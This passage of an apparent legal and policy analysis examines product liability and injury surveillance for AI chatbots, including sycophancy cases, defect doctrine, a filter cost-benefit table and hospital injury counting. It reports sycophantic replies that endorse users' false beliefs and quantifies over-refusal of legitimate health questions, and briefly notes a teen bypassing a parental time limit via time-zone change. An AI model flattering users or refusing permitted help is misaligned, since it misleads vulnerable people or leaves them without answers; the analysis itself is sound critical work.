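Protective measures include filters, age prediction, parental alerts and limits on hours of use. They fail in ways familiar from machine design. Le Jeune and colleagues tested ten moderation systems on their collection of real failures and found a significant gap in protection. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that a teenager could get around Quiet Hours, a setting that lets parents shut ChatGPT off at night, by changing the device's time zone. Article 6 requires an assessor to consider how other products, in this case the teenager's phone, affect the one being assessed.

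Better protection is possible. According to the Institute, some mental health apps for teenagers responded to explicit disclosures by phoning a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. A general assistant has far more users and a much wider range of conversations, so it may not be able to match that. But Guide 51 allows analysts to evaluate a risk by comparing similar products, and 15 minutes is a more useful benchmark than a provider's promise to send alerts in "high-risk situations".

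Warnings come last, whether they are notices that the assistant makes mistakes, reminders that it is not a person, or rules in the terms of use. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser tool that flagged problems such as flattery and overconfidence as they appeared. After two weeks, nearly all of the 45 frequent chatbot users in the study said they were more aware of the dangers, but their behaviour did not necessarily change visibly. These users were volunteers and the flags were specific to their conversations, so a distressed 15-year-old is unlikely to get more from a general notice at the bottom of the screen.

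A crisis hotline number is also information, but it is far more useful than a disclaimer because it gives her something to do. She still has to understand the message around it. The Institute found that ChatGPT's replies to the same mental health prompts became about half as long after the launch, but their reading level rose from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade.

Suppose design changes cut the chance of a harmful reply in the worked example from 1 in 5 to 1 in 20, and better alerts cut the chance that nobody steps in from 1 in 2 to 1 in 8. The overall risk falls sixteenfold, to 1 in 16 million. It moves from high to medium in the grid, so the provider would still have to explain why it accepts the remaining risk.

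It would also have to check whether the safeguards had created new risks, as Guide 51 requires. An alert could put the girl in danger if a parent is violent, and she might stop confiding in anything or anyone if she learns that what she writes can reach her parents. Too many referrals are also a problem. The Institute's experts judged that none of 30 prompts about attention deficit disorder needed a crisis resource, but ChatGPT supplied one for 27 of them. Teenagers who keep seeing hotline numbers they don't need may stop noticing them, even when they need one.

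### The written risk analysis

Under Article 9 of the European Union regulation, a manufacturer must prepare technical documentation before sale. Where the product's possible risks call for it, the documentation must describe those risks, what the manufacturer did about them and the results of any tests. The European Commission adds in its guidelines that the documentation should include every risk the manufacturer has identified, however small, and offers an optional template with a separate entry for each.

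An entry for the girl's case would describe the chain of events, give a source for each probability or label it a guess, and list the safeguards with their test results. The Commission also says that units of a product need their own documentation if they differ in ways that may affect safety. A teen mode therefore probably needs its own file, because its filters and alerts differ from the adult version's.

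A hazard analysis is useful only if it describes the product people get. OpenAI announced alerts about eating disorders on 18 August 2026, and the Youth AI Safety Institute reports that they began working on 10 September. An analysis that counted the alerts as a safeguard from the day of the announcement would have understated the risk for more than three weeks. An analysis may also become out of date whenever the provider updates the assistant, because the old tests may no longer apply.

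The main weakness of Article 9 is that manufacturers assess their own products. Nobody has to approve the analysis before sale, and the authorities see it only if they ask. The analysis is still useful, because a company that has recorded a danger, as Leachco did in its warnings, cannot easily call it unforeseeable later. That could tempt companies to look less carefully for dangers, but if the analysis of a chatbot for the general public left out distressed teenagers, the omission would itself be embarrassing evidence.

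### Failure modes and control

Guide 51's procedure leaves open how an analyst should find hazards. One common technique is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which the analyst lists the product's components, asks how each could fail, and works out what would follow. For an assistant, one component is the software that estimates a user's age. It could mistake the girl for an adult, and she would then lose the teenage safeguards. This failure is realistic. The Youth AI Safety Institute ran about 1,000 prompts over seven days on accounts registered to 19-year-olds, and ChatGPT never moved them to the teen mode, even when testers said they were 13 and its replies acknowledged this.

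Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works less well when harm occurs without any part failing. The girl's assistant may remember her troubles because its memory works, and answer warmly because its provider trained it to. The filter may let her messages through because none of them is explicit. Together, these parts can leave her alone with her distress even though each works as intended.

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method for problems of this kind, grew out of the engineer Nancy Leveson's work on accidents in complex systems. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) explains that Leveson attributed most accidents in software-heavy systems to unsafe interactions and poor control rather than broken parts. The analyst begins with the losses to prevent, such as the death of a user, and the hazards that could lead to them, then maps who or what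 controls what. For every control action, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if it is missing, happens when it shouldn't, comes at the wrong time, or stops too soon or goes on too long. The analyst then turns each unsafe case into a rule that the system must obey.

Parental alerts show how this works. An alert may never arrive, as happened on the Institute's new accounts. It may go to a violent parent. It may come too late. Before the teen mode launched, one alert reached the testers three days after the first crisis-level disclosure. Alerts may also stop too soon. After the launch, the Institute received no repeat of either alert, although the conversations about suicide and eating disorders continued. FMEA could find each of these failures, but an analyst who asks only whether the alert system is working might stop after the first.

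STPA works better for open-ended outputs because it does not need a list of them. A rule such as "the assistant must never be the only one who knows that a child is in danger" applies whatever words the child uses. Building software that can recognise the danger is still the hard part, but the provider knows what the software has to achieve and can test for it.

The analysis can be only as complete as the analyst's map of the system. Tetteh and colleagues built a tool in which language models carry out the analysis, and it automatically creates a space for each of the four questions about every control action. When they used the tool to analyse its own design, a pair of strong models recovered 18 of the 21 principles that the researchers had written for the tool's behaviour. A weaker pair following the same procedure recovered only 12, even though its forms were equally complete.

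A provider would benefit from using both methods, FMEA for parts such as age prediction and STPA for how the parts work together. Neither can find a kind of harm that nobody has imagined. ISO/IEC Guide 51 reflects this limit by describing "safe" as protected from recognised hazards that are likely to cause harm. An analyst in 2022 could easily have overlooked people whose delusions grow as a chatbot agrees with them for weeks, and asking STPA's four questions about every control action would not have revealed the omission.

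## What a defect means when outputs are open-ended

An engineer can confirm that a kettle is defective by taking it apart and finding a loose heating element. An AI assistant can answer the same question safely 9,999 times and dangerously once, without changing in between. The user's messages also help produce the dangerous answer. Whether an assistant is defective therefore depends on how often it gives harmful replies, to whom, and what rate is acceptable.

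Sycophancy, which Mondaq calls a recurring theme in the lawsuits, shows the difficulty of defining a defect when outputs are open-ended. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree* defines the term narrowly, as an assistant shifting its assessment to match the conclusion a user signals she wants. Under this definition, agreeing with a user who happens to be right is not sycophancy.

Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* gives the example of Graciela Dela Torre, who had settled a disability claim with the insurer Nippon Life. When her lawyer refused to reopen the settlement, she gave ChatGPT his letter and asked whether she was being gaslighted. ChatGPT said yes. She fired her lawyers and filed dozens of court papers, and Nippon sued OpenAI for $10.3 million in March 2026. The case is a better example of sycophancy than of who can recover damages for it, because Nippon's loss was purely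 financial and product liability law seldom covers such losses.

### Manufacturing, design and warning defects

A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) gives the example of a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline fracture in the glass. The maker is liable no matter how careful it was, and the injured person does not have to propose a better design.

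A sycophantic reply from ChatGPT is probably not a manufacturing defect, even though OpenAI's Model Spec tells ChatGPT not to be sycophantic. A fractured bottle has a manufacturing defect because it differs from the others on the line, whereas the same model produces both good and bad replies. The law professor Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), concludes that such malfunctions probably don't qualify because they affect the whole product line. A claimant might argue that each reply is a separate product and the Model Spec is its intended design, but that approach would also punish companies for publishing detailed rules. A manufacturing defect in an assistant would be something like a server running a damaged copy of the model.

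Plaintiffs seem to accept this. The *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in San Francisco, has separate counts for defective design and failure to warn, under both strict liability and negligence, but none for a manufacturing defect.

Ramakrishnan would still give claimants some of the same help with proof. If a model encourages a user to kill himself, or endorses the plainly false beliefs of someone with psychosis, he would let a jury infer carelessness from that behaviour alone. Under a comparable rule in the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a court presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use. Either rule would cover only flagrant sycophancy, since an assistant that agrees too readily that someone's boss is unfair has not obviously malfunctioned.

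A design defect affects every copy of a product. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) describes it as a feature whose risks outweigh its benefits. It is debatable whether anyone designs sycophancy. Ramakrishnan accepts that hidden instructions telling a model to please its user are part of the design, but argues that an automated search during training finds the model's weights, which are "discovered rather than designed". If a provider wrote sensible instructions but failed to test for a hidden tendency, the complaint is about testing, and asking jurors to imagine "an alternative design" would confuse them.

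Sharkey has argued in other work that a product claim can rest on choices such as how a developer cleans its training data or tests its models. This seems the better view for sycophancy, which has a known cause. People prefer replies that agree with them, and developers train models partly on what people prefer. A provider that knows this and keeps the same training signal has made a design choice. Ramakrishnan's objection is stronger for tendencies that nobody knew about and for failures by the provider's staff. If an employee ignores a flagged conversation, there may be nothing wrong with the model.

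A product can also be defective because it lacks an adequate warning. A notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes does not warn users that the mistakes tend to favour their existing beliefs. A better notice would include this, and perhaps appear when someone asks for a diagnosis or a judgement on a quarrel.

A claimant suing over a missing warning normally has to show that a proper warning would have changed the outcome. Many American courts help claimants by presuming that the user would have followed it, which is called the "heeding presumption". A provider could try to rebut this with research such as the browser-tool study by Elangovan and colleagues, in which participants became more aware of flattery but did not necessarily behave differently. That defence is risky because, in the magnet case, the CPSC treated the ineffectiveness of warnings as a reason to fault the design.

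### What users expect

The consumer-expectations test asks whether a product performed as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect. The test is easy to apply in extreme cases, since nobody expects an assistant to encourage suicide, but harder to apply to ordinary sycophancy. The Washington Examiner's *Your AI sycophant will see you now* describes a study in *Science* by researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, who tested 11 leading AI systems. The systems endorsed people's choices about one and a half times as often as human respondents did, including choices to deceive or hurt someone. Users preferred the flattering responses and could not tell them apart from the others.

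People who ask an assistant for an assessment expect the answer to depend on the facts, so a biased assistant can fail to meet their expectations even if they like it. A provider could argue that users' strong liking for the assistant shows that it meets their expectations. A claimant could give the better answer that users like it because they don't know about the bias, just as a dieter might like a bathroom scale that reads five pounds light.

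A company's claims about its product also affect what people expect. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued the company in October. Their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, and they can pursue that charge without proving a defect. But they also allege that OpenAI falsely presents its product as "trustworthy and reliable", and a private claimant could use the company's statements to show what consumers had reason to expect.

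The test has limits even where a state uses it. In Soule v. General Motors (1994), the California Supreme Court limited it to cases in which jurors can judge a design's safety from everyday experience. Jurors can judge a reply urging suicide that way, but probably not how much encouragement is right over a three-week conversation. The test also works poorly for bystanders. Ramakrishnan cites a federal appeals court that rejected a claim over fertilizer used in a bomb, partly because the claimant had not shown that the fertilizer "was less safe than would be expected by a farmer". Courts could reject claims by the families of people shot by a ChatGPT user for the same reason.

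The EU test avoids part of this problem. Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is *entitled* to expect or that the law requires. The court decides what the public may reasonably demand, so a survey showing that users enjoy flattery would not be enough to decide the case.

### Risk, benefit and a safer design

Sharkey reports that most American courts now judge designs by some form of risk-utility test, which weighs a design's dangers against its advantages. Few have adopted the Third Restatement's stricter requirement of a reasonable alternative design. California's standard jury instruction lists the factors to weigh as the gravity and likelihood of the harm, the feasibility of a safer design when the product was made, and that safer design's cost and disadvantages. Under this instruction, once the claimant shows that the product's design was a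 substantial factor in the harm, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

That burden matters when the evidence about a model is on the company's servers. According to Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*, the proposed AI LEAD Act would also make developers prove that they used a reasonable alternative design or that none existed. Public Knowledge worries about developers of open-source models, who have little control over what others build with their models.

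Weighing the risk of sycophancy requires measuring it first. *Designed to Agree* proposes giving an assistant the same facts and neutral task twice, changing only what the user seems to want. In one version, the user hints that she hopes her lawyer's letter is wrong, and in the other she gives no hint. The tester compares the assistant's conclusions, confidence and recommended action over many runs, then changes a fact that should affect the answer, such as whether she signed a release.

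Suppose the assistant calls the letter manipulative in 20 of 100 runs without the hint and in 60 of 100 with it. The 40-point difference measures sycophancy, whether or not the letter was manipulative. If removing the signed release barely changes the result, the assistant is responding more to the user's wishes than to her case. *Designed to Agree* also proposes running the test over whole conversations.

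There is good evidence that less sycophantic designs are feasible. Georgetown Law says that companies serious about reducing the risks have strong tools for doing so, and OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025. It is less clear how far a provider should go. *Designed to Agree* counts an assistant that disagrees by default as equally defective, and encouragement is useful to someone learning a language or leaving a violent partner. Under the post's proposal, the assistant could still explain the law in general, but before recommending a step or drafting a document for filing, it would slow down, ask for missing facts and raise the counterarguments.

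### A stricter filter for health questions

Under Judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula for negligence, a precaution is required if its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. *Operational Agency* (2026) applies the formula to AI and defines the burden as the cost and effort of safeguards such as content filters. For an assistant with many users, the larger burden may be the help that users lose when a filter blocks it.

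Take an assistant that receives ten million health questions a month. All the figures here are invented.

- The assistant gives 1,000 harmful replies a month, and one in ten leads to an injury.
- A stricter filter would halve the harmful replies, preventing 50 injuries.
- The filter would also raise the share of legitimate questions refused from 1% to 3%, which means about 200,000 more refusals.

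If each injury costs $100,000, the filter prevents $5 million of harm a month. It is worth having if the average refusal costs the user less than $25.

| What a refused user loses | Cost of 200,000 refusals | Net effect of the filter |
|---|---|---|
| $5, because everyone soon finds the answer elsewhere | $1 million | Gain of $4 million |
| $25 on average | $5 million | None |
| $5 for 180,000 users, and $400 for 20,000 who have nobody else to ask | $8.9 million | Loss of $3.9 million |

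Under the first row's assumption, the assistant looks defective without the filter, because the filter would have made it safer at little loss to users. Under the last row's assumption, lacking this filter does not make it look defective. The engineering is the same in both cases, and only the estimate of what people lose differs. A tenth of the refused users bear nine-tenths of that loss.

The comparison can also be made in injuries alone, without putting a price on an unanswered question, which may seem artificial. If one in 400 of the 20,000 people with nobody else to ask is harmed because they get no answer, that is 50 injuries, as many as the filter prevents. The filter would then move injuries from one group to another without reducing the total.

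A claimant could do better by proposing a narrower filter. Suppose 5% of the questions come in conversations with signs of distress, and these questions produce 60% of the harmful replies. Applying the stricter filter only there would prevent 30 injuries and cause 10,000 additional refusals, which would be worthwhile unless the average refusal cost more than $300. The average is $44.50 on the last row's figures, so the narrow filter gains about $2.6 million, while the broad one loses $3.9 million. The assistant could therefore be defective for lacking the narrow filter but not for lacking the broad one. If refusing to answer distressed people does more than $300 of damage per refusal, the better alternative is a more careful answer.

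Trials are badly suited to counting these losses. The injured person or their family is in court, but the people who got no answer about a safe dose of medicine never learn that the case concerns them. Ramakrishnan argues that if a developer were liable whenever someone used dosage information for self-harm, it would make its model "clam up" far more often than is desirable. *Designed to Agree* raises a similar concern about legal questions, since an assistant may be the only help readily available to people who cannot afford a lawyer. A jury should therefore hear evidence of who would lose help under the claimant's proposed design.

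### Failure rates above zero

Providers can fairly say that no amount of training will eliminate harmful replies, so if any harmful reply made an assistant defective, every assistant would be defective.

Under design-defect law, a product can cause harm without being defective. Tens of thousands of Americans die in car crashes each year, but courts do not call cars defective for that reason. They ask whether a particular fuel tank or roof could have been safer. Medicines harm some patients at known rates and stay on sale because they help many more. In its discussion of defamation by language models, *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) likewise treats a design as not defective if no better one was available at the time.

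A high failure rate can also count as a defect in itself. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that a court could treat a pacemaker or implanted defibrillator from a series with an abnormal risk of failure as defective without proof that the particular device was faulty. The same reasoning could apply to an assistant with an abnormally high rate of dangerous replies, although a court would first have to decide what rate is normal.

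The comparison with medicines weakens here. Drug companies run clinical trials, regulators review them, and a doctor usually decides whether a patient should take the drug. Nobody has comparable data on injuries caused by assistants. Sharkey would make the two systems more alike by combining safety review before release with lawsuits afterwards.

Scholars disagree about how the law should treat harm that no known precaution would have prevented. According to Ramakrishnan, Gabriel Weil thinks that negligence law cannot deal with such harm because a court cannot identify a precaution the developer should have taken, so he would make developers strictly liable. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a dangerous product can itself be negligent, as a Pennsylvania court held for drugs too harmful for anyone to use. He found no case in which an AI developer had argued that a model's dangerous behaviour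 was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers instead say that they took reasonable precautions. OpenAI, for example, said in Raine that GPT-4o had passed thorough testing before release.

Ramakrishnan's answer is convincing for sycophancy, since developers have known about it for years. Weil's concern is more serious for a danger that appears only after release, even though the developer tested for everything anyone had thought of.

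### An answer that helps one user and harms another

The maximum safe dose of a common painkiller is useful information for a parent with a feverish child and dangerous information for someone planning an overdose. It seems odd to call the same answer defective for one but not for the other.

American drug law has dealt with a similar problem. Under the Third Restatement, a prescription drug's design is defective only if informed, reasonable doctors would not prescribe it to any class of patients. A drug that helps some people and kills others can therefore be lawful, because doctors are supposed to prescribe it only to patients it suits. No doctor stands between an AI assistant and its user, but the assistant can often learn about the user from the conversation. Ramakrishnan suggests that a model may be defectively designed if it reveals where nearby tall buildings are even to users who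 have shown clear signs of imminent suicidal intent.

Under that approach, a court would examine how the assistant responds to warning signs, and the painkiller answer alone would be weak evidence of a defect. The approach does not help when the user gives no warning sign. The assistant then has no more information than a pharmacist selling a packet of tablets to a stranger, and finding the design defective would mean requiring the assistant to withhold the answer from everybody.

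### Usefulness without a benchmark

A jury can compare a lawnmower with other lawnmowers because they all cut grass. An AI assistant writes code, explains contracts and keeps lonely people company, so it is hard to value its benefits or identify a reasonable substitute. A provider could try to win every case by counting all of the assistant's benefits against the harm in that case.

Courts can avoid this by assessing each feature separately, as in *Garcia*, an approach Chambers calls function-focused. They would then count only the benefits the assistant would lose if the provider changed the feature at issue. A provider should not be able to justify sycophancy by pointing to the assistant's help with tax forms, just as a carmaker cannot justify an unsafe fuel tank by pointing to the value of driving.

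However, a chatbot's features cannot always be changed separately. Training a model to challenge users more often may also make it colder towards someone who is grieving, so evidence about an alternative design has to come from tests of the whole assistant.

The provider will also struggle to argue that nothing better was feasible if a competitor's assistant is about as useful and noticeably less sycophantic. But all 11 systems in the *Science* study were sycophantic, so a provider would prove little by showing that its assistant matches the industry. The test in *Designed to Agree* doesn't require a rival product, because it compares one assistant's answers to the same facts.

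### Causation and the user's own decisions

Sycophancy harms people by influencing their decisions. Dela Torre chose to fire her lawyers, and a provider can say that the choice was hers. In more tragic cases, the person may have been ill before the conversations began. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT, after its upgrade to GPT-4o, caused the mental illness and suicide of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin. To win such a case, the claimant must show that the defect itself caused the harm, not just that Shamblin used ChatGPT heavily before he died.

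Statistics may not prove that sycophancy caused a particular user's harm. Suppose that in a year 100 of every million vulnerable users would seriously harm themselves anyway, and that sycophancy raises the number to 130. For any one of the 130, the chance that sycophancy caused the harm is 30 in 130, or about 23%. Civil claimants normally have to show that their account is more likely than not to be true. On these invented figures alone, every claim would fail, including the 30 that are justified.

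Conversation logs can help a plaintiff prove causation. A person exposed to a toxic chemical seldom has a record of what it did to them, but a log may show someone wavering, asking the assistant for its view, and acting on the answer within minutes. McGuireWoods notes that the alleged defect in these cases is the way chatbots generate new content and reinforce ideas through continuous feedback. If that is right, the user's decision is part of how the defect causes harm, because the design reinforces whatever the user is leaning towards.

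Courts have also relaxed the rules where strict proof would defeat a whole class of deserving claimants. In Zuchowicz v. United States (1998), a case about an excessive dose of a prescription drug, Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may find that the act caused it. Ramakrishnan expects judges in AI cases to be similarly flexible where there is strong evidence of carelessness. According to Chambers, plaintiffs' lawyers will try to show carelessness by arguing that the company knew people would rely on the output and could have designed the system to slow, qualify or escalate its advice.

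Even so, causation seems to be the hardest of these objections for claimants to overcome. A relaxed rule can get a case to a jury, but the jury still has to decide what a troubled person would have done after a more honest reply. Causation is less of an obstacle for a safety authority, which could act on the 30 additional injuries in every million users without identifying which injuries were the additional ones.

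## Counting injuries linked to assistants

A safety authority can act on 30 additional injuries per million users only if somebody has counted them. The United States has a system for counting injuries linked to household goods. It has always been rough, and recent cuts have made it rougher, but nothing comparable exists for AI assistants.

### How NEISS works

The CPSC's National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS) gathers injury records from a sample of hospital emergency departments. The agency sorts the country's hospitals into children's hospitals and four sizes of general hospital, and draws a random sample from each group. According to Griffin's *Modernization or Misstep?* (2026), a coordinator at each sampled hospital reads the day's emergency records, picks out those that meet the agency's criteria and gives each a product code. Walk-behind and riding mowers, for example,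 have different codes.

Under CPSC's *NEISS Coding Manual* (2020), the coder can enter up to three products for each case, along with the diagnosis, the patient's age and a description of up to 400 characters. NEISS counts injuries "associated with (not necessarily caused by)" products, so the coder does not have to decide whether a product was at fault. The National Safety Council's *Consumer Product Injuries* therefore lists 3.1 million injuries associated with stairs, ramps, landings and floors in 2024, though presumably few of those products were defective.

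Each hospital in the sample represents others like it. Its weight is roughly the number of hospitals in its group divided by the number that report. The table uses figures from CPSC's *Supporting Statement for Collection of Information*, a filing in which the agency justifies the system to the White House budget office.

| Group | Hospitals in the country | Planned sample | Reporting in 2024 | Weight as planned | Weight in 2024 |
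|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's | 65 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Small | 2,984 | 43 | 31 | 69 | 96 |
| Medium | 860 | 26 | 18 | 33 | 48 |
| Large | 528 | 12 | 10 | 44 | 53 |
| Very large | 286 | 11 | 10 | 26 | 29 |

So one injury treated at a small hospital counts as about 96 nationally, and one treated at a children's hospital counts as about eight. The agency then adjusts the weights to match the national total of emergency visits.

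### From 6,099 cases to a national figure

In 2023 the sample hospitals recorded 6,099 injuries associated with toys. The agency was still using an older sample that year, so the weights in the table do not apply, but the method was the same. Adding up the weights of these cases gave a national estimate of 184,621 injuries, or about 30 per recorded case.

CPSC's *National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS) Online* gives the sampling error as a coefficient of variation, which is the standard error divided by the estimate. For toys it was 0.12, so the standard error was:

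184,621 × 0.12 ≈ 22,150

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, in this case about 43,400. The true figure therefore probably lay between 141,000 and 228,000. (The agency, working from an unrounded coefficient, published 142,012 to 227,229.)

That is a wide range for more than 6,000 cases. If the cases were independent and had equal weights, the standard error would be about 1.3% of the estimate instead of 12%. But they came from at most about 100 hospitals, and patients at the same hospital resemble each other. The interval also doesn't account for other sources of error, such as miscoded records and injured people who never went to hospital.

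Even so, NEISS data can show whether a rule works. In its magnet rule, CPSC (2022) estimated that from 2010 to 2013 emergency departments treated about 2,300 people a year for swallowing magnets. The figure fell to 1,300 a year from 2014 to 2016, when the agency announced and enforced an earlier rule on magnet sets, and rose to 2,400 a year after a court threw that rule out. Three-quarters of the estimated cases had no record of the type of magnet product. The agency inferred that many involved magnet sets because the earlier rule had covered only those.

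NEISS is much worse at finding rare dangers. With all 100 hospitals taking part, coders would read about 4.5 million of the country's 156 million emergency records a year, or 3%. A type of injury that sends 35 people a year to emergency departments would appear in the sample once a year on average, and in more than a third of years it would not appear.

### The system after the cuts

CPSC's injury surveillance system had 77 of its planned 100 hospitals at the start of 2025 and roughly 70 by July 2026, leaving 14 states with none, according to the agency's announcement of the system's replacement, CPSC Modernizes Decades-Old Injury Surveillance System to Protect More Americans, Faster (2026).

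NEISS has also lost the part that would have mattered most for chatbots. From 2000, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) paid some of the hospitals to record all injuries, including assaults and self-harm. This All Injury Program ended in April 2025 after layoffs and budget cuts at the CDC. Carrier Management (2025) quoted a source who expected NEISS to collect between 20% and 65% less data. The CPSC's plans for 2025 support the upper end of that range, since the program was to supply 700,000 of 1.15 million records. About 38,000 of them would have concerned self-inflicted violence.

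The replacement, NEISS-R, is due by early 2027. A contractor, Konza Health, will extract data from hospitals' electronic records, which should be faster than having people read them. But Konza wants identifiable records of every emergency patient and told hospitals they had to take part, as KFF Health News' *Trump Administration Demands Hospitals Share Emergency Room Records* reported in July 2026. Konza says it will remove names and addresses before passing records to the agency. Mass General Brigham, a large Boston hospital group, declined to join. By late August the agency was telling hospitals that participation was voluntary, according to Robles (2026), in *Trump administration softens demand for hospitals to share emergency room medical records*.

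NEISS-R could help count chatbot-linked injuries in one respect, because the records it seeks include suicide attempts, which NEISS coders leave out for anyone over 12. However, a diagnosis code for self-harm does not show whether a chatbot was involved. Without a trained coder in the hospital, a chatbot would appear in the record only if a busy doctor happened to note it.

### Reports from companies and the public

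Under section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act, makers, importers, distributors and retailers must report dangerous products to the CPSC. The agency's rules allow five working days for information to get from an employee to the chief executive, ten working days to investigate and 24 hours to report. A company can report a product without admitting that it is defective, which makes reporting less risky.

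Section 15(b) reports don't provide a count of injuries, because the duty to report arises from a suspected danger, whether or not it has hurt anyone. One report may involve no injuries or many. Section 37 also requires a manufacturer to report if three suits alleging death or grievous injury from the same product model end in settlement or a judgment for the plaintiff within a set two-year period. To apply this to an assistant that updates every few weeks, someone would first have to decide what counts as "the same model".

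Article 20 of the European Union regulation comes closer to a count, because it applies to every serious accident. A manufacturer that learns of one must notify the authorities of the country where it happened "without undue delay", through an online portal. If the European Commission is right that chatbots are products, the duty already covers assistants. The first paragraph of Article 20 refers to an accident "caused by" a product, and a provider might argue that nobody has proved its chatbot caused a suicide. The second paragraph weakens that argument, because it defines notifiable accidents as occurrences "associated with the use of a product" that led to death or serious effects on health, including illness. On that wording, a provider that learns of a user's suicide after months of conversations about it should notify the authorities even if it disputes that the chatbot caused the death.

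Consumers can also report injuries themselves. In 2008, Congress ordered a public, searchable database of complaints, and CPSC's *Publicly Available Consumer Product Safety Information Database* (2010) set the rules for it. The agency sends each eligible complaint to the manufacturer, which can comment before publication. Complaints can help identify new dangers, but their number depends on how many people know where to complain, and a single news story can multiply them.

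### Trying the same count for an assistant

In 2025 Audrey Eichenberger and two other doctors in Seattle described a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read about the dangers of table salt and, after consulting ChatGPT, had spent three months using sodium bromide instead. Bromide is toxic in such amounts, and he developed paranoia and hallucinations. His case is probably about as easy for injury surveillance to detect as any involving a chatbot, because he was physically ill, went to hospital and told the doctors about ChatGPT.

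NEISS would probably still not have recorded the connection, because it has no product code for an assistant. A coder could have entered the chemical, or perhaps the computer. The agency often adds codes for new products, so this gap is the easiest to close. It would be harder to have staff ask about chatbots and record only the conversations that seem related to the injury. Most American teenagers use chatbots, so if staff asked only about use, the data would link chatbots to most teenagers' injuries, including unrelated ones such as sprained ankles.

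NEISS coders would never see most harm from chatbot conversations. The NEISS manual defines injury as damage to the body, and none of its 30 diagnosis codes is psychiatric, although there is an "other" category. Someone who becomes dependent on a chatbot, or whose marriage ends because of a delusion, may see a therapist or nobody. A count based only on emergency departments would include bromide poisonings and overdoses but miss nearly everything else, so data from psychiatric clinics, crisis lines and surveys would also be needed.

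Eichenberger and her colleagues also could not say which version of ChatGPT the man had used. They guessed from the dates that it was GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, but they never saw his conversation. When they asked GPT-3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide but no specific health warning. Their test makes his account more believable, but it can't establish what he read. In other cases, the version a person used may no longer be available to test.

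Causation was fairly clear in his case, since bromide has known effects and he recovered in hospital. It is much less clear in psychiatric cases. Joseph Pierre and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco described a 26-year-old woman who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. Her chat logs included the reassurance "You're not crazy". But she was also taking a prescribed stimulant and had slept very little, and either can contribute to psychosis. Drug safety agencies grade the link in such cases as certain, probable, possible or unlikely, and a register of chatbot injuries could do the same.

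Even a complete list of carefully graded cases would lack a comparison group. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million American users would see about 14,000 of them die by suicide each year even if it had no effect, and many would have talked to it in their last weeks. If the assistant raised the rate by 1%, there would be 140 more deaths a year, a difference that chance alone could produce from one year to the next. The assistant might also prevent some suicides, which injury reports would not record.

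Lonely and distressed people may use chatbots more, so comparing users with non-users would not show whether chatbots caused their injuries. The magnet figures suggest that comparing the same population before and after a change would be better. A provider could make a stronger comparison than the CPSC could with magnets by giving a new safeguard to a randomly chosen half of its users a month before the rest, though it would still need to find out which users in each half were injured.

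### What has been counted so far

The AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, is the best-known public collection of reports alleging that an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Volunteers and editors gather the reports, mostly from the press, and group those about the same event. The database holds well over 1,000 incidents, but these involve self-driving cars, deepfakes and faulty face recognition as well as chatbots.

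The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated monitor that scans news articles from around the world, uses language models to pick out those about AI harms, and groups articles about the same event. It covers far more news than volunteers could read. Both collections, though, depend on what journalists report, so they will quickly include a lawsuit by a family that appeals to the press but may never include a man who quietly stops taking his medicine.

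Incident collections also tend to lack the information a safety regulator needs. Le Jeune and colleagues used a company-centred scheme in which a user's complaint counts as low severity if the company did not respond, but a safety authority would worry most about complaints that everyone ignored. In 69% of the incidents, the company made no change to its system.

Clinicians have better evidence about individual patients, but only about a small number of them. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, said in August 2025 that he had seen 12 people that year who were hospitalized with psychosis connected to AI use. He reported this on social media, without comparison patients, so it justifies little beyond further investigation.

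Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues in Denmark searched the notes of nearly 54,000 patients of one region's psychiatric services for mentions of chatbots, then read the notes they found. In 38 patients, or about one in 1,400, the notes were compatible with a harmful effect, most often worsening delusions. The true figure could well be higher, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots and many patients would not have brought them up. It could also be lower, because someone whose delusions are getting worse for other reasons may start talking to a chatbot about them. The method is still the most promising so far, since it covers a defined group of patients and would be cheap to repeat each year. Adding one standard question about chatbots to psychiatric intake forms would improve it a great deal.

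ECRI, an American nonprofit that investigates the safety of medical technology, put the misuse of AI chatbots first among its ten health technology hazards for 2026. Its experts choose the list by judging factors such as how severe, common and preventable each hazard is. They gave examples of chatbots that suggested wrong diagnoses and, in one test, approved a placement of a surgical electrode that could have burned the patient. The ranking doesn't include an injury rate, so it doesn't show that chatbots hurt more patients than the other hazards do.

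Lawsuits give the most detail about what chatbots wrote, because the families often have the logs. But the 33 coordinated California cases are a poor basis for estimating an injury rate, because a family has to find the conversations, connect them with the death and persuade a lawyer to take the case. Settlements may also keep the evidence secret.

### What governments have asked providers to report

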